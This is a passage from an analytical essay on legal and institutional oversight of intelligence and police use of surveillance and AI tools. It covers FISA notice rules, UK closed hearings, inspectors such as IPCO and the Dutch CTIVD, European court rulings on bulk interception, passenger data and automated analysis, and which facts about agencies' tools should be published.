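A defendant can't challenge surveillance he doesn't know about. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act therefore requires the government to notify him before it uses evidence "obtained or derived from" such surveillance against him. Whether he is notified can depend on how the government interprets "derived". Until October 2013 the Justice Department gave no defendant notice of surveillance under Section 702, although it had told the Supreme Court that defendants would be notified. Reuters reported the same year that the Drug Enforcement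 Administration had trained agents to conceal secret tips by recreating the trail with ordinary police work. A lead from an AI tool is easy to conceal in the same way. If an agency's tool flags someone, and customs officers then stop his container in a "routine" check, he may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

A defendant who is notified of surveillance isn't entitled to see the file. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance application without the defence, and may disclose parts of it to them only if she can't otherwise decide whether the surveillance was lawful. In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered disclosure to the cleared lawyers of a terrorism suspect, Adel Daoud, but an appeal court reversed the order. It was apparently the first of its kind since Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance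 Act in 1978. In practice, a defendant can argue that the law is unconstitutional or that an intercepted message means something harmless, but he can't check whether an analyst's search met the rules.

In English criminal trials, prosecutors can't show the jury evidence that is kept secret from the defence. They can ask the judge to let them withhold sensitive material, a procedure called public interest immunity, but if withholding it would make the trial unfair, they must disclose it or drop the case. British law generally bars intercepted phone calls and messages from criminal trials, so investigators mostly use them as leads.

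In a closed hearing, a judge can decide the case on evidence that one side never sees. Britain uses closed hearings in appeals against deportation on national security grounds and, since the Justice and Security Act 2013, in civil lawsuits. The person concerned and their lawyers leave the room, and a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, argues on the person's behalf. After reading the closed material, the advocate can't discuss the case with the person without the court's permission.

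Suppose Britain wants to deport the freight agent, partly because an AI summary placed him at a meeting in the port on 3 March. He was in hospital that day, but he can't say so because he doesn't know which date matters. The special advocate knows the date but can't ask him where he was. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted his movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. Telling the freight agent the date would meet this minimum, but the courts have not applied it to deportation appeals.

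The special advocate can still find the error if the closed file includes the raw output and its sources, since she would see that no document mentions a meeting. She would find it harder to expose a fault in the software. In 2011, when the government was planning the new closed hearings, special advocates complained that they could not in practice call their own evidence. An advocate who suspects that Webb set the face-match threshold too low may therefore have no independent expert to test it.

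## Outside inspectors and what the public can see

A special advocate can read one secret file, and only after somebody has brought a case. Other outside bodies can inspect files without waiting for a complaint.

Four tests help in comparing these bodies: whether the inspector's job and budget are independent of the people she inspects, whether she can get into the agency's systems and logs herself, whether her staff understand the software, and whether she can stop a practice she finds unlawful.

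| Body | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Power to stop a practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | The president can remove them | Broad, but some agency heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Own auditors and investigators | None, they recommend |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Both parties by law, but one member in April 2026 | Records of federal agencies | Small staff | None, it advises |
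| Congressional committees | Separate from the president | What agencies provide or a subpoena obtains | Mostly policy staff and lawyers | Can change the law or cut funds |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Senior judges, whom the prime minister appoints | Documents and systems, by law | Inspectors and six expert advisers | Judges can refuse warrants, inspectors can only report |
| Dutch prior-review body (TIB) | Separate from the ministers | The agency's application | Legal and technical members | Can block an operation before it starts |
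| Dutch review body (CTIVD) | Parliament nominates its members | Direct access to the agencies' systems | Own investigators | Can order the destruction of some data |

### American inspectors and a board without a quorum

Inspectors general work inside an agency or department but report to both its head and Congress. Their audits can be blunt, as when the Pentagon's inspector general contradicted the NSA's claims about its administrators. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, which requires giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

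In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI. One of its concerns was that vendors add AI features to existing commercial software without always disclosing them, which means the FBI may be using AI it has never evaluated. An agency that registers only the models it knows about would miss those features.

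Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board five seats and allowed no party more than three. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum. One of them, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist, so the board lost technical skill as well as independence. Its staff could still publish the April 2026 report on Section 702 because a full board had approved the project in December 2024 and adopted a policy for operating without a quorum. According to the board, the White House, the agencies and Congress also received a classified version.

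The missing vote matters because the board split three to two in 2023 in favour of having a court approve searches for Americans. Beth Williams, the only member listed in 2026, was in the minority. The staff report covers only changes since 2023, so it doesn't address that dispute. In 2024 the board also asked for public comments on AI in counterterrorism, but it lost its quorum before publishing any findings. In May 2025 its staff published a review of face matching at airport checkpoints that recommended keeping it voluntary for travellers.

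Congressional committees have the strongest powers, because they can rewrite the law or withhold money, but their access is limited. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly searched a computer network that Senate investigators were using to examine the agency's detention programme. The CIA ran the network, so its administrators could see what the investigators were reading. The 2024 surveillance act lets some members of Congress attend hearings of the surveillance court, though the oversight board's staff describe this attendance as limited. The committees have published little about how analysts use AI.

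### Britain's double lock

British intelligence agencies need two approvals for their most intrusive warrants. A minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, reviews that decision before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency, the review can come afterwards, within three working days. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced this arrangement, known as the double lock.

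The double lock also covers some searches of messages that an agency already holds. If GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has intercepted messages in bulk and an analyst wants to read those of someone known to be in Britain, the agency needs a "targeted examination" warrant. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 104 such warrants for intercepted messages, and judges refused none. American reform groups want a similar rule for the FBI, but the British figure can't be compared with the FBI's search counts because one warrant can cover many searches. The British rule protects the content of messages much better than data about who contacted whom.

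In 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 applications (less than 0.2%), a total that includes applications from the police. This could mean that the applications were good or that the judges were deferential. In another 93 cases the judges asked for more information, and most applicants then supplied it or revised their applications, so the judges influenced more cases than they refused.

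A judge can only assess what the agency tells her. In 2019 Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, found that MI5, the domestic security agency, had kept intercepted data unlawfully. His judges had approved warrants based on MI5's incorrect assurances about how it handled data. Only inspectors with access to the systems can check such assurances. In 2023 the commissioner ordered a focused inspection of how MI5 identified protected data when it first examined new bulk datasets, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*.

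The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) now asks about AI during inspections. Its framework covers AI features in ordinary office software, as well as tools that analyse data obtained under a warrant, decide what to keep or delete, or help write the warrant application. A model that drafts an application also shapes what the minister and the judge read. So far IPCO has published the framework but no finding about a particular AI system. It promised an update in its 2025 report, but in August 2026 the newest edition listed on its *Annual Reports* page was still the one for 2024. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) has planned a review devoted to AI in the intelligence agencies. *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, published by IGIS, lays the groundwork for that review.

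IPCO relies on a panel of six part-time advisers for technical advice. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* examines whether the panel is fit for this task. Its members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024. The chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023). The advisers can help inspectors ask better questions, but they don't have the capacity to test every model in the three agencies.

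IPCO's independence has limits too. The prime minister appoints its judges, and IPCO (2025) announced that three of them had been reappointed for another three years. The Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO oversees some 600 public authorities and warns that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO certain documents, the first time any authority had refused it documents, and released them only in September 2024 after the commissioner objected.

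Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agencies' policies, spending and operations (ISC, 2025). It has no part in approving warrants. In its press notice, the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resourcing and remit.

Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government plans a new independent body to monitor police use of biometrics and enforce standards. The body could oversee police face matching, and its enforcement powers would go beyond what IPCO's inspectors can do when they find a fault.

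### What Dutch inspectors found in the logs

The Netherlands divides approval and inspection between two bodies. The TIB checks a minister's permission for intrusive methods, such as hacking, before the agencies use them. If it finds the permission unlawful, the operation can't start. The CTIVD inspects what the agencies do afterwards.

The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (June 2026) covers bulk datasets, large collections in which most people are of no interest to the agencies. The agencies put each dataset into one of three access classes. In the strictest class, a team needs permission that lasts at most 12 months, and a team leader must approve the reasons for each search. The report found several cases in which staff had access to restricted data without authority, or after their authority had ended. The agencies had discovered and reported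 most of these cases themselves.

The logs had a subtler fault. They recorded who had searched which data, but often couldn't show whether that person had been allowed to. Suppose Hall searches a restricted dataset on 3 March and moves to another team in May. In June an auditor finds her name in the log and looks up her permissions. She needs to know the value of

allowed(Hall, dataset, 3 March),

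but the system can tell her only

allowed(Hall, dataset, today).

Access rules had also changed over time, which made the past even harder to reconstruct. Storing the permission and the version of the rule with each log entry would solve this, as would keeping a dated history of both. The seven records a challenger needs include the user's authority for the same reason.

The CTIVD also examined selected datasets in detail and found no sign of improper algorithms or careless use. This is reassuring but limited, because the inspectors relied partly on logs that were not enough to establish whether access was authorised.

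The CTIVD also found that some departments used bulk datasets for support work, such as improving models, without applying the normal rules. The agencies argued that only a few staff could reach the data because support work was separate from intelligence work. The CTIVD accepted this as a reasonable safeguard in practice, but found the arrangement unlawful because no law allowed it. Even a sensible division of roles does not replace the legal rules on how long an agency may keep data or who may use it.

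In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), ministers conceded that the legal basis was missing. They accepted most recommendations, including better logs, but warned that the technical work would take a long time. They rejected one proposal, a framework for deciding when the agencies should assess several datasets together, because they feared that harmless datasets would fall under strict rules merely because someone could combine them with others. The worry is reasonable, but AI search tools make combining datasets routine. A list of car owners and a list of phone subscribers may each reveal little, but joining them to location data can show one person's movements through the day.

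The CTIVD can order the destruction of some datasets if a minister extends their use unlawfully. It had never formally done so, but it once told an agency that it intended to. The agency then withdrew its request and stopped keeping the data. This power covers only data obtained by intrusive methods such as hacking. It does not cover data that the agencies bought or received from informants, although the CTIVD found that those datasets were more often in the restricted classes.

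According to the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026), the inquiry took almost 21 months from its announcement in September 2024. An agency could replace a language model several times in that period.

### Three European judgments

European courts have made some of these good practices legal duties. The most important judgment for intelligence agencies came from the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in May 2021. Big Brother Watch and other groups had brought the case after Edward Snowden disclosed that GCHQ was copying internet traffic in bulk.

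The court held that a state may intercept messages in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". It described four stages: an agency collects messages, applies search terms, has analysts examine the results, and keeps or shares what they find. Each stage is more intrusive than the last, so the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each. British law at the time failed because a minister authorised the interception without independent approval, the warrant application did not describe the categories of search terms, and the agency could use terms linked to an identifiable person without prior approval.

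The judgment requires an independent body to approve the operation as a whole. For a search term linked to an identifiable person, approval inside the agency is enough if it includes "separate and objective verification" of the reasons. A colleague may therefore approve the search, as at the FBI, but must check the reasons before signing. Britain had already replaced the old law with the double lock by the time of the judgment.

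In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to Belgium's law on airline passenger data. Airlines send each passenger's name, route and payment details to a government unit, which uses software to compare them with databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court upheld the EU directive behind the law but interpreted it narrowly.

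The EU Court of Justice ruled that a passenger information unit may not use a self-learning system that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. A passenger can't effectively challenge a result if nobody can tell why the software flagged him. It is less clear whether the ruling excludes a model that learned from data and then stays fixed. Such a model can't change its own criteria, but the reasons for its results may be just as hard to understand.

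A person must also review every match by non-automated means, under clear rules that ensure consistent decisions, and the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The court noted that human review found at least five in six of the people the systems identified in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. Reviewers evidently caught many errors, but the figure doesn't show how many they missed.

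The court applied the same logic to access. After six months, officials need approval from a court or another independent authority to see a passenger's full data. Belgium had let its passenger data unit give that approval, and the court ruled this out. A unit that holds and analyses the data has an interest in its use, so it can't act as the outside check.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on similar laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police join their existing databases and analyse the data automatically to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse used a platform built on software from the US company Palantir thousands of times a year. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

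The court treated automated analysis as a new intrusion, separate from the original collection, because software can reveal things about a person, who may be a witness or a victim, that no single file contains. How much justification police need depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method. For the most intrusive analysis, they need facts that point to a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. The court also said that self-learning systems need special safeguards, and it warned about errors and hidden manipulation in software from private companies.

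This reasoning affects the administrator most, because when Webb connects a new database, he can change how intrusive every later search is and therefore how strong the reason for it must be. Under the judgment, parliament must itself set the main limits on data and methods. Where it leaves details to the police, they must document and publish their rules. The court's approach also supports the CTIVD's rejected proposal, since both start from what the combined data can reveal.

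German states have continued to adopt such software. In 2025 Baden-Württemberg's police agreed a contract with Palantir months before the state parliament passed a law in November allowing the software's use. Buying a system first puts pressure on lawmakers to permit it. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, which had helped bring the 2023 case, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's rules. The federal interior ministry also wanted automated analysis for federal police forces, and its plans were still in dispute in early 2026.

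### Privacy International's study of British agencies

On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the most direct recent attempt to find out how British agencies use AI. The group had no access to the agencies' systems and relied on limited public information and on assumptions based on other countries' practice and what AI tools can do. In a companion article, Privacy International describes piecing its account together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements.

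The group concludes that the agencies are probably using AI to summarise, translate, build profiles, analyse sentiment and find important facts in large collections. The then heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote publicly in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information. The claims about sentiment analysis and the choice of targets rest more on inference, so the group qualifies them with "likely" and "appear to be".

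The legal findings are easier for anyone to check because the laws are public. The study finds that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps on AI. The group wants more effective safeguards and outright bans on some uses, especially automated decisions.

The group also concludes that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", which seems too strong because judges review the agencies' warrants and IPCO's inspectors now look for AI. But the law regulates how agencies acquire and examine data much more closely than which model they choose or how often it errs, so the group is right that an agency could follow the Act and still use a poor tool.

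None of the three agencies appears to have replied publicly by early December. In an earlier paper on ethics, GCHQ committed itself to fairness, transparency and accountability in its use of AI and invited debate, but outsiders have no figures to check whether it has kept those commitments.

The law has also become looser for some data. *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) supported lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, provided a Judicial Commissioner approves the classification. Parliament adopted such a regime in 2024. The approval requirement is valuable because an agency that wants to train a model has an interest in calling its data harmless.

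### What the public can find out

US civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI tools, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, so the list may include a tool that sorts benefit claims but not one that searches intercepted messages. British departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions, also with an exemption for national security.

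Under the EU's AI Act, police and border agencies register most high-risk systems in a closed part of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. Inspectors can then ask about tools they would otherwise not know existed. Intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement too.

Statistical reports on the intelligence agencies measure legal permissions better than the work of software. IPCO reports 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, most of them for data about phone and internet use. Only 27 were bulk interception warrants, but one of those can cover an enormous number of messages. The warrant count is the same whether an analyst then runs ten searches or a model reads everything. The figures also depend on what authorities report, and IPCO had to correct its 2022 and 2023 figures because of possible double counting. More informative statistics would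 include the number of automated analyses, the number of leads they produced and the share of those leads that turned out to be wrong.

Court rulings can explain a practice in more detail than a table can. US law requires the government to consider releasing important surveillance court opinions, but this can take a long time, as with the unpublished ruling of March 2026. Groups can also sue for documents. EPIC has sued the Justice Department for records on risk assessment tools, and the Department of Homeland Security for records on a programme that reportedly estimated how likely a person was to commit a crime.

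The complaint routes differ mainly in what a person must already know. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the challengers could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal doesn't require such proof. It can examine the secret files itself, order an agency to delete data and award compensation. If it finds nothing unlawful, it normally tells complainants only that it has not ruled in their favour, so they don't learn whether anyone was watching them. The CTIVD's complaints department can issue binding decisions, including an order to end an investigation.

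These routes work only if people think of using them. Research reported by Computer Weekly found that the British public knows little about what national security agencies do.

Staff know far more than outsiders, and an administrator may be the only person who has noticed that a threshold has changed or that a log is incomplete. US intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible before it goes to the agency head and then to Congress. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump and Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. It would be safer to let the inspector general send credible complaints straight to the congressional committees. Edward Snowden went to journalists instead of an inspector general. He exposed legitimate operations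 along with questionable ones, but without him the Strasbourg court would probably not have had its surveillance case.

### How much needs to stay secret

Agencies have good reasons for keeping some facts about their tools secret. A smuggler who knows that the software flags anyone who makes three calls before a shipment will make only two. A hostile service that knows which documents train a model can plant false ones. Even the total number of uses can be revealing if an agency uses a method only a few times a year, and foreign partners may stop sharing information if they expect it to become public.

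These arguments apply to details that would help someone evade or deceive a tool. They're much weaker for the rules about who must approve a search, the share of leads that prove false, or how often staff broke the rules. The FBI's figures have been public for years, and the CTIVD published its full findings on faulty access controls without a secret version or annex. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction for passenger data. It held that people must be able to understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to sue, but they needn't know the criteria themselves, which a court can examine.

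A workable division would give each group what it can use:

| Information | The public | Inspectors | A judge hearing a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of tool, legal basis and who approves their use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers of uses, false leads and breaches | Yes, in ranges where small numbers are sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds, search terms and training data | No | Yes | Where relevant |
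| The record of one person's case | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row is most often missing. An enemy can rarely learn from a published error rate how to make a tool fail, though an agency could object that the rate reveals how often it fails. A range such as "between 5% and 10% of leads" would reveal less, and a legislator could still learn from it whether analysts are checking a handful of mistakes or thousands.

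Secrecy about the other rows is acceptable only if the inspectors can do the checking that the public can't. When a board has no quorum or a commissioner has to wait a year for documents, the agency should have to publish more until the inspectors can do their job again. At present, the public tends to see less at such times, because much of what it sees comes from the inspectors' reports.
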